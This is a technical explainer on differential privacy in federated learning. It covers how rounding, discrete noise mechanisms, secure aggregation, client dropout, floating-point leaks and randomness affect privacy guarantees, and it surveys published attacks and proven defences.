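Suppose the two possible updates again have length 1 and point in opposite directions, but each is spread evenly over a million coordinates. If the client sends the sign of every noised coordinate, each sign reveals very little, but with δ = 0 the small privacy losses add up to an ε of about 1,600. With δ = 0.00001, ε is about 7.6, compared with 10 without rounding. This improvement is much smaller than in the one-parameter example.

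Finer grids add even less privacy. Rounding to the nearest level with a step of half the noise's standard deviation removes only about 2% of the information about a small change in the input. The privacy accountant should use the unrounded noise unless someone has worked out the worst-case privacy loss for the rounded vector, including the effect of sampling.

### Using the rounding error as the noise

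Rounding an update after adding the noise is safe, but it introduces an error that usually isn't counted towards the privacy guarantee. Ling and colleagues call the approach suboptimal for this reason, and Shiu and Ling (2026) repeat the criticism in *Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Adaptable Mechanism*. Their alternative, CEPAM, designs the rounding so that its error is itself the Gaussian or Laplace noise.

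The method builds on subtractive dithering, in which the client and the server share a random shift. The client adds the shift before rounding, and the server subtracts it afterwards. For example, a client with the value 0.3 might round to whole numbers. If the shift is 0.4, the client rounds 0.7 to 1, and the server subtracts 0.4 to get 0.6. If the shift is −0.2, the client rounds 0.1 to 0, and the server gets 0.2. Over all possible shifts, the error is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, whatever the client's value.

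To get Gaussian errors, the client and the server also choose the grid step at random. The area under a bell curve can be divided into horizontal slices, wide near the bottom and narrow near the top. Picking a random point under the curve is the same as picking a slice and then a uniformly random position within it. If the step equals the width of a slice chosen this way, the overall error follows the bell curve exactly. CEPAM extends this to several coordinates at a time by drawing new shifts until the error falls inside the required shape.

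*Compression with Exact Error Distribution for Federated Learning* (Hegazy, Leluc and colleagues, 2023) studies two versions for single coordinates. One rearranges the slices so that the step is at least about 2.35 times the noise's standard deviation, which limits the number of possible messages. If 100 clients together need noise with a standard deviation of 1, each needs noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. For values between −1 and 1, each client then has at most ten possible messages, so a message fits in four bits.

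The accuracy gains in published tests are small. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Ling and colleagues report improvements of 0.6 to 2.0 percentage points over other methods for one type of network and 0.4 to 1.0 for another. Shiu and Ling report 0.8 to 1.1 points for a version that compresses gradients, and they also prove that training converges.

These methods require a different kind of trust from rounding after full local noise, because the server knows the shift and the step. To the server, the message is therefore a fixed function of the client's value. With a step of 2.4, two values 1.2 apart produce different messages for half of all possible shifts, and the server can then tell them apart with certainty. The quantisation error acts as private noise only against people who don't know the shared random numbers. CEPAM therefore assumes a trusted server and protects clients from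 one another and from users of the final model.

Secure aggregation hides individual messages from the server, but it only works if the messages can be added before decoding. Random steps that differ between clients prevent this addition. If all clients use the same fixed step, their messages can be added, but the sum of the uniform errors is bounded and does not give a valid privacy guarantee. Hegazy and colleagues solve this with a random scale and shift that all clients share, chosen so that the total error is exactly Gaussian.

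In a test with 500 clients and 75 coordinates, the method of Hegazy and colleagues needed at most 2.5 bits per coordinate on average. The distributed discrete Gaussian mechanism of Kairouz, Liu and Steinke needed up to 18 bits for the same accuracy at the same ε, but it also gives differential privacy against the server. Under Hegazy and colleagues' method, the server receives only the sum of the messages, but it has the shared random numbers, so clients have to trust it to release only the noisy result.

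Chaudhuri and colleagues design the noise and the compression together for a server that clients don't trust, without using shared random numbers. The client first rounds its value at random to a small grid, then picks its message using a table of probabilities. A program chooses this table in advance to minimise the variance while meeting a given ε and keeping the average correct. The simplest table uses one-bit messages. For values between 0 and 1 and ε = 1.67, the client sends the true bit 84% of the time, as in the sign example, and the server decodes the two messages as −0.23 and 1.23 to correct for the wrong bits.

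## What if each client adds only a share of the noise before rounding?

Rounding can then destroy the privacy guarantee. Each of the 100 clients in a round adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 1. The guarantee of ε ≈ 4.4 for one round covers that noisy sum and anything computed from it. But if the clients round their messages before secure aggregation sums them, the server receives the sum of the rounded messages, which can't be computed from the unrounded sum.

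If two clients have noised values of 0.4 and 0.4, both round to 0 and the server receives 0. If the values are 0.8 and 0, the server receives 1. The unrounded sum is 0.8 in both cases, so no function of that sum could give both results.

Rounding preserves each client's own guarantee, because the rounded message is a function of that client's noised update. But a share of 0.1 gives ε ≈ 92 for one round, which is too large to protect the client.

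The clients must round their messages before secure aggregation starts, rather than leave the rounding to the server. The protocol hides messages by adding random whole numbers modulo some number m, so the messages must be whole numbers too.

### When rounding removes the noise

Suppose each of the 100 clients holds either 0 or 1, adds its share of the noise and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. A client's share changes its message only if it exceeds 0.5 in either direction, which is five standard deviations. Rounding therefore removes a client's share with probability above 0.999999. In 99.994% of rounds it removes all 100 shares, and the server receives the exact sum.

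An observer who knows that the other 99 values add up to 40 can then subtract 40 from the total to get the last client's value. For this one round, ε is above 10 at δ = 0.00001. Privacy gets worse with more clients. If 400 clients each add noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the total noise before rounding still has a standard deviation of 1, but each client's noise has to reach ten of its own standard deviations for rounding not to remove it, and ε is above 47.

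Rounding once, after summing, would have been safe. The full noise would change the rounded total about 62% of the time, and ε would be at most 4.4.

Rounding does less harm on a finer grid. With a step of 0.001, a share of 0.1 spans 100 steps, and rounding barely changes it. The usual proof still doesn't apply, because, as Bao, Zhu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Skellam Mixture Mechanism*, rounded Gaussian samples are no longer Gaussian. The proof relies on Gaussian shares adding up to Gaussian noise and on the known Rényi bound for Gaussian noise, and neither applies after rounding. They add that earlier systems with distributed noise had largely neglected the problem.

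The difficulty arises only when a client relies on other clients' noise. *Differential Secrecy for Distributed Data* (Talwar, 2022) describes a protocol in which each client splits its vector between several servers and adds enough noise to protect the pieces without other clients' noise, so rounding the pieces is ordinary post-processing.

### Rounding first and adding whole-number noise

The remedy is for each client to round its update to the grid first and then add noise that takes only grid values, so the message needs no further rounding. The server receives the sum of the rounded updates plus the sum of the noise shares, which is again a bounded quantity plus noise. But the designer has to work out how much rounding can increase an update's norm and the distribution of the summed noise shares.

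The distributed discrete Gaussian mechanism of Kairouz and colleagues works as follows:

1. The client clips its update to length 1 and divides it by the grid step h, which turns the grid points into whole numbers.
2. It flips the signs of randomly chosen coordinates, using a list of signs that all clients share, and multiplies the result by a Walsh–Hadamard matrix. For d coordinates, every entry of this matrix is 1/√d or −1/√d.
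3. It rounds each coordinate at random to one of the two nearest whole numbers, so that the result is correct on average. If the rounded vector is too long, the client repeats the rounding.
4. It adds discrete Gaussian noise to each coordinate. The probability of a whole number x is proportional to the height of a bell curve at x.
5. It reduces each coordinate modulo m and passes the message to secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum modulo m.
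6. The server shifts the result to a range centred on zero, then reverses the matrix, the signs and the scaling.

The second step rotates the update, which keeps its length the same but spreads it evenly over the coordinates. For example, an update with a single non-zero coordinate of 1 becomes one with a million coordinates of 0.001 or −0.001. Without the rotation, all 100 clients could have their whole update in the same coordinate, so the range would have to run from −100 to 100. With a step of 0.001, that takes 18 bits. After the rotation, the 100 updates add up to roughly 0.1 per coordinate at most, which is much less than the noise, and 14 bits are enough.

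The shared signs can be public, because the privacy proof doesn't depend on them. A fast algorithm can do the rotation in only about d log d operations, but it requires the number of coordinates to be a power of two. In one test, Kairouz and colleagues used a model with 5,000,500 parameters, which grows to about 8.4 million coordinates after padding with zeros. They also describe a version based on the Fourier transform that needs only an even number of coordinates.

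### Why the modular step is harmless

Reducing numbers modulo m before adding them does not change their sum modulo m, whereas rounding them first can change the rounded sum. Take the messages 17 and 28 with m = 10. Reducing them first gives 7 and 8, which add up to 15, or 5 modulo 10. Adding them first gives 45, which is also 5 modulo 10.

The server therefore receives exactly what it would get by adding the full noisy messages and reducing the total once. The total before reduction is differentially private, and the reduction uses only that total, so the result is also differentially private by post-processing.

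The modular step can still reduce accuracy, because totals outside the range wrap around. With m = 10 and a range from −4 to 5, the server reads a true total of 6 as −4. In the running example, a 14-bit range with a step of 0.001 leaves room for more than four standard deviations on each side, so at most about 60 of the million coordinates wrap around per round.

In tests on estimating an average, Kairouz and colleagues found that allowing only two standard deviations caused visible errors. A wider range requires either more bits or a coarser grid.

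### How much rounding lengthens an update

The noise has to hide the longest rounded update a client could send. Rounding to multiples of h moves each of the d coordinates by less than h, so it can lengthen an update by at most h√d. With a clipping bound of 1, a million coordinates and a step h of 0.001, a rounded update has length at most 1 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 2.

This worst case is extremely unlikely, because it requires almost every coordinate to round the wrong way. Random rounding adds at most h²/4 to the expected square of each coordinate, so the expected squared length is at most 1 + 0.25. With so many coordinates, the actual length is almost always close to √1.25 ≈ 1.12 or below. The client can therefore set a limit just above this value and round again whenever it exceeds the limit. For a clipping bound c, the limit Δ is given by

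$$\Delta^2 = c^2 + \frac{h^2 d}{4} + \sqrt{2\ln(1/\beta)}\;h\left(c + \frac{h\sqrt d}{2}\right),$$

or by the worst case (c + h√d)² if that is smaller. Here β is an upper limit on the probability that an attempt fails.

Kairouz and colleagues use β = e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.61, which makes the square root equal to 1. In the running example, Δ² is then 1 + 0.25 + 0.0015, so Δ is about 1.12. The noise has to grow by 12% instead of doubling. A client needs at most about 2.5 attempts on average.

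The next table shows how the step affects the maximum length. *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* (Kalinin and Pagh, 2026) gives the bound for rounding to the nearest grid point, which is 1 + h√d/2 here. Rounding to the nearest point can bias the average. The last column gives the bits per coordinate for repeated rounding, with noise scaled to the new length and room for four standard deviations on each side.

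| Step | Nearest point | Random rounding | Random rounding with repeats | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 11 | 5.10 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.12 | 14 |
| 0.0001 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.001 | 17 |

Going from 12 to 14 bits cuts the required noise by a factor of more than four. The next three bits reduce it by only about 11%.

Rejecting long vectors introduces a small bias, because the remaining outcomes no longer average to the original update. Kairouz and colleagues bound the length of this bias by βh√d/(1 − β) for each client. At β = 0.61 the bound is about 1.5, larger than the update itself, although they expect the real error to be far smaller. In a model this large, the designer can choose a much smaller β with almost no effect on Δ. At β = 0.00001, Δ is still 1.12, and the bound on the bias falls to 0.00001.

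A designer who ignores the extra length would report an ε that is too small. If the total noise stays at 1 while an update can have length 1.12, the simple Rényi conversion gives ε ≈ 3.3 for the 1,000 rounds instead of 2.5. If the length can reach 2, the conversion gives ε ≈ 16.9.

### Adding up discrete Gaussian shares

A single discrete Gaussian gives the same Rényi guarantee as a continuous one if the protected values are whole numbers, but the sum of several discrete Gaussians is not itself a discrete Gaussian. For example, if two clients each add noise with a scale of half a grid step, the total noise is 0 about 64% of the time, compared with 56% for a single discrete Gaussian with the combined scale. The difference arises because two equal shares always add up to an even number, which makes even totals more likely.

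The discrepancy disappears quickly as the shares get wider. If each of n clients adds noise with a scale of s grid steps, Kairouz and colleagues measure it with

$$\tau = 10\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\exp\!\left(-2\pi^2 s^2\,\frac{k}{k+1}\right).$$

They prove that the sum's Rényi guarantee is at least as strong as that of Gaussian noise with the two bell curves τ√d standard deviations further apart. In the running example, the curves are 1 standard deviation apart. If each share were only one grid step wide, τ√d would be about 0.55 for a million coordinates, a serious loss. At two steps it is below 10⁻¹², and at the example's 112 steps it is effectively zero.

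Some earlier work overlooked the discrepancy. According to Kairouz and colleagues, other work avoided it by having all clients generate the same noise from a shared secret seed. Any of those clients could then subtract the noise from the published result.

With 16 bits per coordinate, the method was nearly as accurate as central Gaussian noise in the settings Kairouz and colleagues considered relevant. They tested it on averages of random vectors and on three federated tasks, including recognising handwriting from 3,400 writers and predicting the next word in Stack Overflow posts by 342,477 users.

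### Skellam noise

*The Skellam Mechanism for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Agarwal, Kairouz and Liu, 2021) uses whole-number noise that needs no correction when clients add their shares. Skellam noise is the difference between two independent Poisson counts with the same mean. Poisson counts add up to a Poisson count, so Skellam shares add up to Skellam noise. Standard numerical software can generate Poisson counts, whereas a discrete Gaussian needs a special sampler that engineers may implement incorrectly.

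The cost is a slightly weaker guarantee than for Gaussian noise of the same variance. For total variance V, Agarwal and colleagues prove that the Rényi privacy loss at any whole-number order α above 1 is at most

$$\frac{\alpha\,\ell^2}{2V} + \min\left\{\frac{3A}{2V},\ \frac{3A}{2V^2} + \frac{(2\alpha-1)\,\ell^2}{4V^2}\right\}.$$

Here ℓ is the maximum length of a rounded update, and A is the maximum sum of the absolute values of its coordinates, both measured in grid steps. The first term is the Gaussian privacy loss. In the running example, with a step of 0.001 and α = 8, this loss is 4 for a client certain to take part in one round, and the second term adds about 0.000004.

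With a fine grid, choosing Skellam over discrete Gaussian noise therefore makes almost no difference to ε. Skellam noise has a clearer advantage when many clients each add a very small share and few bits are available, because the discrete Gaussian correction is then largest. In tests on averages, Skellam noise matched Gaussian accuracy even with 10,000 clients, given enough bits.

Bao and colleagues draw the noise from a mixture of two shifted Skellam distributions. The message is then a whole number even though the update isn't, so the client doesn't have to round the update first, which would increase its length. They report consistently better accuracy than with the other methods they tested.

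### Binomial and Poisson-binomial mechanisms

An older system, cpSGD, uses binomial noise, which is the number of heads in a series of coin flips. The total of many clients' flips closely resembles Gaussian noise, but it has a limited range. With 100 flips, the noise lies between 0 and 100. If a client's value of 1 can raise the total to 101, that total proves the client took part.

Such an output is rare enough that δ can cover its probability. But the likelihood ratio is infinite there, so the Rényi divergence is infinite at every order above 1. Kairouz and colleagues therefore consider binomial noise poorly suited to long training runs, because the usual methods for adding up privacy losses and accounting for sampling don't apply.

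The Poisson-binomial mechanism also uses coin flips, but the client's value sets the coins' bias. For example, a client with a value x between −1 and 1 could flip 16 coins that each land heads with probability 1/2 + x/4, and send the number of heads. On average that is 8 + 4x, so the server can subtract 8 for each client and divide the total by 4 to get an unbiased estimate of the sum. Every number of heads from 0 to 16 is possible whatever x is, so no output rules out any value of x, and the Rényi divergences are finite. The client also needs no separate rounding step. Using more coins makes the sum more accurate but reveals more about x.

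### Accounting for sampling

Random sampling improves the guarantee for discrete noise too. Bao and colleagues state a formula that works for any mechanism under Poisson sampling. For a whole-number order α, one round costs at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\!\left[(1-q)^{\alpha-1}(1+(\alpha-1)q)+\sum_{k=2}^{\alpha}\binom{\alpha}{k}(1-q)^{\alpha-k}q^k e^{(k-1)\varepsilon(k)}\right],$$

where ε(k) is the mechanism's Rényi privacy loss at order k without sampling. For Gaussian noise, ε(k) is k/(2σ²), and the formula becomes the exact one used earlier. For discrete Gaussian or Skellam noise, the designer inserts an upper bound on ε(k) instead.

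In the running example, these bounds are so close to the Gaussian values that the total is again about 2.5, provided the designer has added the extra 12% of noise. A tighter conversion from Rényi privacy lowers the total to about 2.1. For continuous Gaussian noise, the full privacy loss distribution gives a total of 1.8, but no comparable calculation exists for the discrete mechanisms. Kalinin and Pagh wrote in 2026 that they knew of no tight analysis of any discrete mechanism with sampling, even Poisson sampling.

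The obstacle is the number of possible updates. The reduction to one dimension works because continuous Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, whereas whole-number noise depends on the directions of the grid. Two rounded updates of the same length can have different privacy loss distributions, depending on how that length is spread over the coordinates. Agarwal and colleagues note that there are far too many combinations to check one by one. They can calculate the exact distribution for a single number but rely on Rényi bounds for whole models. (Kalinin and Pagh's own mechanism keeps the Gaussian analysis by rounding a fully noised value, which doesn't help clients who each add a share.)

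Both teams used general sampling bounds for their own noise and the exact Rényi formula for the continuous Gaussian baseline. Despite this disadvantage, the discrete mechanisms came close to the baseline's accuracy.

Kairouz and colleagues drew exactly 60 or 100 clients per round in their federated tests, but the Gaussian formula they used assumes Poisson sampling. Their published ε values may therefore be too low for the sampling they ran. The mismatch affects both kinds of noise, so it shouldn't change the comparison much.

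### When clients drop out

If a client disconnects before sending its message, its share of the noise is missing from the total. If 20 of 100 clients drop out, the standard deviation of the total noise falls from 1 to √0.8 ≈ 0.89, while the norms of the remaining clients' updates stay the same. For a client who takes part in that round, ε rises from 4.4 to about 5.0. If 20 clients drop out in every round, the simple Rényi conversion gives an ε of about 3.3 for the whole run instead of 2.5.

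Dishonest clients have the same effect. A client may send a message without noise, or tell the server its noise, which the server can then subtract. So n in the theorem of Kairouz and colleagues is the number of trustworthy clients, not the number selected. If half of the clients in the running example add no noise, ε for one round rises to about 6.6.

The system can prepare for this by making every share larger. *Distributed HDMM* (Sedimo, Lashua and colleagues, 2025) does so in a protocol for statistical queries such as census tables. If at most a fraction θ of the clients is corrupt, each client divides the variance of its share by 1 − θ, so that the honest clients' noise is enough by itself. For θ = 0.3, this raises the standard deviation by about 20%, which is more noise than necessary if every client turns out to be honest.

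In tests with 1,000 clients and θ = 0.05, Sedimo and colleagues found an error close to that of central noise. Local noise and shuffled messages had roughly ten times the error. The same allowance can cover dropouts if the server cancels any round missing more than the planned fraction of clients.

### A protocol analysed with the wrong noise

*Efficient Differentially Private Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Stevens, Skalka and colleagues, 2021) presents a faster form of secure aggregation that hides each update behind a mask based on a hard mathematical problem. The initial privacy analysis added up the clients' noise as if it were continuous, but the clients round their noisy updates to four decimal places before the updates are summed. Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis "incorrectly assumes continuous Gaussians".

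They replaced it with the theorem for sums of discrete Gaussians. The two analyses gave such similar values of ε that their graphs were indistinguishable.

The corrected analysis still doesn't quite match the algorithm. In the published steps, each client adds continuous Gaussian noise to its clipped update and then rounds the result, but the theorem covers whole-number noise added to values already on the grid. The analysis also uses the original clipping bound, even though rounding can make the update longer. Rounding to four decimal places could add up to 5% for a model with a million parameters.

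The practical harm is probably small, because rounding barely changes a share of noise that spans many grid steps. In the running example, a share of 0.1 would span 1,000 steps. But the stated guarantee needs a proof for the messages the clients actually send. The simplest correction would be for each client to convert its clipped update, check the length of the result and then add discrete Gaussian noise.

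## Does the argument survive computer arithmetic?

The argument holds only if the software uses a more careful way of generating noise than the textbook methods. The proofs assume noise drawn exactly from a continuous bell curve, whose values have infinitely many digits. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. The resulting rounding is far too small to affect accuracy, but it leaves a pattern in the output that can reveal the value the noise was added to.

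A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers depends on their size. Between 1 and 2 the gap is 2⁻⁵², between 2 and 4 it is twice that, and near zero it is much smaller.

### Outputs that only one dataset can produce

Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, explains the danger with a simple case. If a system adds only even noise to a count, anyone can tell from the output whether the true count is odd or even, however large the noise is.

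Floating-point noise has a similar flaw. To generate Laplace noise, which follows a two-sided exponential curve, a program usually picks a random number between 0 and 1 and takes its logarithm. The random numbers are evenly spaced but their logarithms aren't, so after rounding, some floating-point values come up several times and others never do. Adding the noise to 0 therefore produces a different set of possible outputs than adding it to 1. With noise of scale 3, for example, 1.5 + 2 × 2⁻⁵² can come only from a true value of 1, and 1.5 + 3 × 2⁻⁵² only from 0.

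An output that is impossible under one dataset rules that dataset out, so no finite ε holds with δ = 0. In Mironov's tests with scales up to 3, a single output ruled out a dataset at least 35% of the time. At a scale of a million, where ε should be 0.000001, this still happened almost 40% of the time. Mironov used the flaw to reconstruct a database of 18,000 records from PINQ, a system for private queries. The attack took fewer than 1,000 queries and used a total privacy budget of less than 0.000001.

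Gaussian noise is harder to attack because many programs generate it in pairs from two random numbers. Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021), in *Are We There Yet?*, found a way to test such pairs. In one common method, two standard noise values s₁ and s₂ satisfy

$$R^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{2}\right) = \text{a whole number},$$

apart from rounding errors, where R is the number of steps into which the generator divides the range from 0 to 1. An observer with two candidate datasets subtracts each candidate's true values from the output and checks which remainder passes the test. Variants of this attack worked against the noise generators in NumPy, PyTorch and the programming language Go.

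Jin and colleagues also attacked federated training with Opacus. A client computed a gradient with 26,010 coordinates from 64 images of handwritten digits, added noise and sent the result to the server. The server tried to tell whether one image had been swapped for another. When the other images all showed the same non-zero digit and the new image showed a 0, the server was right up to 92.56% of the time. The largest ε in the test, 0.68, allows at most about 80% accuracy, even when doubled to cover replacement. The server did no better than chance when the swapped image resembled the rest of the batch, but a privacy guarantee has to cover both cases.

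### Filling the gaps is not enough

Some libraries responded by generating noise without gaps. Haney, Desfontaines and colleagues (2022), in *Precision-based attacks and interval refining*, show that the addition itself still leaks. Adding any 64-bit number to 1 gives a multiple of 2⁻⁵³, but adding noise to 0 leaves the noise unchanged, and small noise values can have finer digits than that. An output with finer digits therefore can't have come from 1. With Laplace noise of scale 1, about a quarter of outputs gave the input away in three libraries that already had floating-point defences: diffprivlib, SmartNoise Core and OpenDP. (The last two required users to switch on floating-point noise and warned them that it was risky.)

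The same leak could affect the running example. Suppose one client's update has 0.001 in each of a million coordinates that everyone else leaves at 0. If the client is absent, about 260 of the million noisy values will have digits too fine to have come from adding noise to 0.001, even if the noise has no gaps, and any one of these values proves that the client is absent.

Rounding can also cause errors in the sum before noise is added. Mironov gives a sum whose first term is 2³⁰, followed by about a billion terms of −2⁻²³. Adding 1 to the first term makes the gap between floating-point numbers too wide for the small terms to register, so the computed sum changes by 129 instead of 1. Noise scaled to a sensitivity of 1 is then far too small. *GPM* (2025) reports that Casacuberta and colleagues later found such errors in basic operations to be more widespread than people had believed. A server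 that sums clipped updates therefore needs to either bound the floating-point error or use whole-number arithmetic, as secure aggregation already does.

### Does rounding afterwards repair the damage?

The post-processing theorem can't fix a floating-point value whose digits leak information, because that value has no useful privacy guarantee to preserve. Rounding to a coarse, fixed grid discards the digits that leak, so the rounded output can still be private, but showing this requires a separate proof.

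The proof compares each grid point's probability under computer arithmetic with its probability under exact arithmetic. A coarse grid cell contains a huge number of floating-point values, so a few missing or repeated ones barely change the cell's total probability. If computer arithmetic changes the probability of each grid point by at most one part in 10¹⁵, roughly the accuracy of 64-bit numbers, then ε increases by at most about 0.000002 over a million coordinates and 1,000 rounds. With 32-bit numbers, the change could be one part in 10⁷, and the bound on the increase in ε would be 200. Machine-learning software often uses 32-bit numbers, so a coarse grid isn't enough by itself. *Preserving differential privacy under finite-precision semantics* (Gazeau, Miller and Palamidessi, 2013) reached a similar conclusion in a more general setting. It showed that finite precision breaks differential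 privacy in general, but that a slightly weaker guarantee survives under certain conditions.

The program must round the noisy value, not just the noise. Mironov points out that if it rounds only the noise, to multiples of 2⁻³², two true values that differ by 2⁻³³ can never produce the same output. The program must also round each noisy sum before using it, because the usual privacy accounting assumes that the observer sees every sum.

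The noise must also be able to reach every grid point. *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (Fu and Wang, 2026) identifies several cryptographic systems that fail this requirement. They use evenly spaced fixed-point numbers, which Mironov had considered immune to the original attack. These systems draw standard noise on the grid and then multiply it by a public scale. If the grid step is 0.01 and the scale is 3, the noise is always a multiple of 0.03, so true values of 0 and 0.01 never give the same output. Fu and Wang's attack succeeded almost every time at scales of 2 or more, including against DP-BREM⁺, a system for federated learning. They propose drawing noise of the right size directly on the grid.

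### Which defences have proofs

Mironov's own defence, the snapping mechanism, protects a single number with Laplace noise. It limits the true value to a range from −B to B, adds noise of scale λ, rounds the result to a multiple of the smallest power of two that is at least λ, and limits it to the range again. For a sensitivity of 1, Mironov proves that

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{\lambda} + \frac{2^{-49}B}{\lambda},$$

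provided that B is between λ and 2⁴⁶λ. With λ = 1 and B = 1,000, the second term is about 0.000000000002. The rounding adds an error of up to half a grid step, which is always less than λ.

The proof uses post-processing only for an ideal version with exact arithmetic. It then shows that the random numbers leading to each output form an interval, and that floating-point errors barely move its ends. This step requires a logarithm that always rounds to the nearest floating-point number, which standard mathematical software often doesn't guarantee. The Diffprivlib source code recommends installing a separate package for this.

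Susag and Hsu (2026), in *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit*, checked actual programs by computing the exact probability of every output, using 16-bit numbers to keep the calculation manageable. For ordinary Laplace noise, they found outputs that were possible from only one of the inputs 0 and 1. For the snapping mechanism, they verified the expected guarantee for the same two inputs at three privacy settings. With λ = 1 and B = 10, the guarantee was ε = 1.06. The excess over 1 is larger than in Mironov's formula because 16-bit arithmetic is less precise.

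Haney and colleagues' interval refining also has a proof. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and repeatedly picks one half at random. After each choice, it uses arithmetic that tracks rounding errors to work out which noisy values the remaining interval could produce. It stops when all of them round to the same floating-point number. The output is therefore an exactly noised value rounded once, and the rounding preserves the privacy guarantee because it is post-processing. Their Laplace version produced 30,000 values per second. At that speed, a million coordinates would take about half a minute per round.

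Other defences only make known attacks harder. Holohan and Braghin (2021), in *Secure Random Sampling in Differential Privacy*, aim to stop attackers from working backwards from a noise value to the random numbers behind it. Opacus adopted this idea in its secure mode, which combines four Gaussian draws into each noise value (NHS England, *Opacus' secure mode*). Combining draws does not address the precision leak, which attackers can exploit without working backwards. Kalinin and Pagh describe secure mode as a heuristic without a formal guarantee.

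Google's libraries draw whole-number noise and round to a fixed grid. Haney and colleagues did not find these libraries vulnerable to their attack, but they list drawbacks: the designer must choose the grid in advance, the method adds a small δ, and it doesn't extend easily to other mechanisms. The discrete Gaussian from *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (Canonne, Kamath and Steinke, 2020) avoids floating-point noise, but it requires rounding the data first and doing a separate privacy analysis.

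### The dithered Gaussian mechanism

The ordinary Gaussian analysis still applies to Kalinin and Pagh's dithered Gaussian mechanism. Conceptually, the mechanism adds Gaussian noise to each coordinate and rounds the result to a grid with a random public shift, called a dither. The implementation computes the probability of each grid point and draws one directly, without ever computing the unrounded value.

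Let x be the true value of a coordinate, σ the standard deviation of the noise, ξ the grid step and γ the shift, as a fraction of a step. The grid points are ξ(k + γ) for whole numbers k. The mechanism picks k with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\xi(k+\gamma+\frac12)-x}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\xi(k+\gamma-\frac12)-x}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is again the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. This is the area under the noise curve between the two edges of the grid cell.

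For example, let x = 0.3, σ = ξ = 1 and γ = 0.2. The grid points are …, −0.8, 0.2, 1.2, … and the cell around 0.2 runs from −0.3 to 0.7. The mechanism outputs 0.2 with probability Φ(0.4) − Φ(−0.6) ≈ 0.38, 1.2 with probability 0.26 and −0.8 with probability 0.22. Changing x to −0.7 would change these probabilities but not the set of possible outputs.

To draw a grid point, the program generates a random number bit by bit until the bits determine the output. In the example, the output is 0.2 if the random number is between 0.274 and 0.655. The bits 01 place the number between 0.25 and 0.5, so the output could still be −0.8 or 0.2. If the next bit is 1, the number is between 0.375 and 0.5, so the output must be 0.2. Kalinin and Pagh's software generates bits in blocks and does most of the calculation in 64-bit arithmetic with a safety margin of 10⁻¹². It uses slower, more precise arithmetic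 for any cases that remain unclear.

The output has the same distribution as a rounded Gaussian output, so by post-processing it keeps the Gaussian guarantee at every stage of the accounting, including sampling and composition. The shift can be public because it doesn't depend on the data or the noise. In the running example, ε after 1,000 rounds is still about 1.8, without the looser Rényi bounds that discrete noise requires. The data also don't need to be rounded beforehand, so the sensitivity stays at 1.

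The random shift makes the rounding error uniform between −ξ/2 and ξ/2 and independent of the Gaussian noise. The total variance is therefore

$$\sigma^2+\frac{\xi^2}{12}.$$

With ξ = σ, the standard deviation rises by about 4%, and with ξ = σ/2 by about 1%. A coarser grid needs fewer random bits. At ξ = σ, the dithered mechanism needs, in theory, less than three bits per coordinate, however large the noise. Discrete Gaussian noise with the running example's step of 0.001 needs about 12. In practice, the dithered mechanism's program uses about 16 bits per coordinate, and the discrete Gaussian implementation that Kalinin and Pagh compared it with uses about 320.

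These savings matter because secure random bits are slow to generate. Kalinin and Pagh note that training VaultGemma, a private language model with a billion parameters, took petabytes of randomness. They tested their mechanism by training an image classifier and fine-tuning BERT, a language model with about 100 million parameters. Training with their mechanism and secure randomness took 3–7% longer than with ordinary Gaussian noise, and accuracy was almost the same. Discrete Gaussian noise made the image classifier's training about 45% longer and BERT's more than three times as long, and it reduced accuracy more.

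The discrete version in these tests rounded gradients without first rotating them, which saves time but reduces accuracy. With rotation, it would have been about 20 times slower. The 3–7% figure also depends on large batches, because noise generation is a larger share of the work when batches are small.

The mechanism suits a server that adds central noise or a client that adds full local noise. Its noise can't simply be split among clients, because each client would then round its message before the messages are added together. Kalinin and Pagh leave a version for secure aggregation to future work, so for now, clients that split the noise need the whole-number mechanisms.

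### Unpredictable randomness

Exact arithmetic doesn't help if an observer can predict the noise. Ordinary random number generators, designed for simulations, compute all their output from a short seed. If the seed has 32 bits, an observer can try all 4.3 billion possibilities, subtracting the noise each one generates from the noisy sum. In the running example, the noise in a million coordinates has a length of about 1,000, while the sum of 100 clipped updates has a length of at most 100. The right seed therefore leaves a much shorter vector than any wrong seed would, and that vector is the exact sum of the updates.

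The choice of clients needs the same protection. A developer answers in *Cryptographically Secure RNG in Opacus* that training with batches chosen by an insecure generator is still private, but its privacy guarantee can't include amplification by sampling. In the running example, ε is then about 18 instead of 1.8 against anyone who reconstructs the coin flips. If phones flip their own coins, each phone needs a secure generator.

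Opacus' *Privacy Engine* documentation says secure mode uses a secure random number generator for both noise and shuffling. Secure mode is slow, so the documentation recommends leaving it off during experiments, then turning it on to train the final model from scratch. The experimental models don't have the same protection, so a team shouldn't publish them under the same guarantee.

### Running time

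The time a program takes to generate noise can also reveal the noise. Some discrete samplers flip a coin until it lands heads and use the number of flips as the size of the noise, so larger noise takes longer. Jin and colleagues tested a timing attack on a private sum of credit records. The sum used Laplace noise from Google's library, which also took longer to generate when the noise was larger. An attacker who saw the output and the running time had to decide whether one record was 0 or 5,000, and was right 69% of the time at ε = 1 and up to 99.65% at larger ε.

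The attack requires precise timing measurements, for example from another program on the same machine, and works best when the system draws a single noise value. In model training, an observer usually sees only the total time for many values, which reveals much less about any one of them. The dithered mechanism has no special protection, because it takes longer when the random number falls near the edge of a cell.

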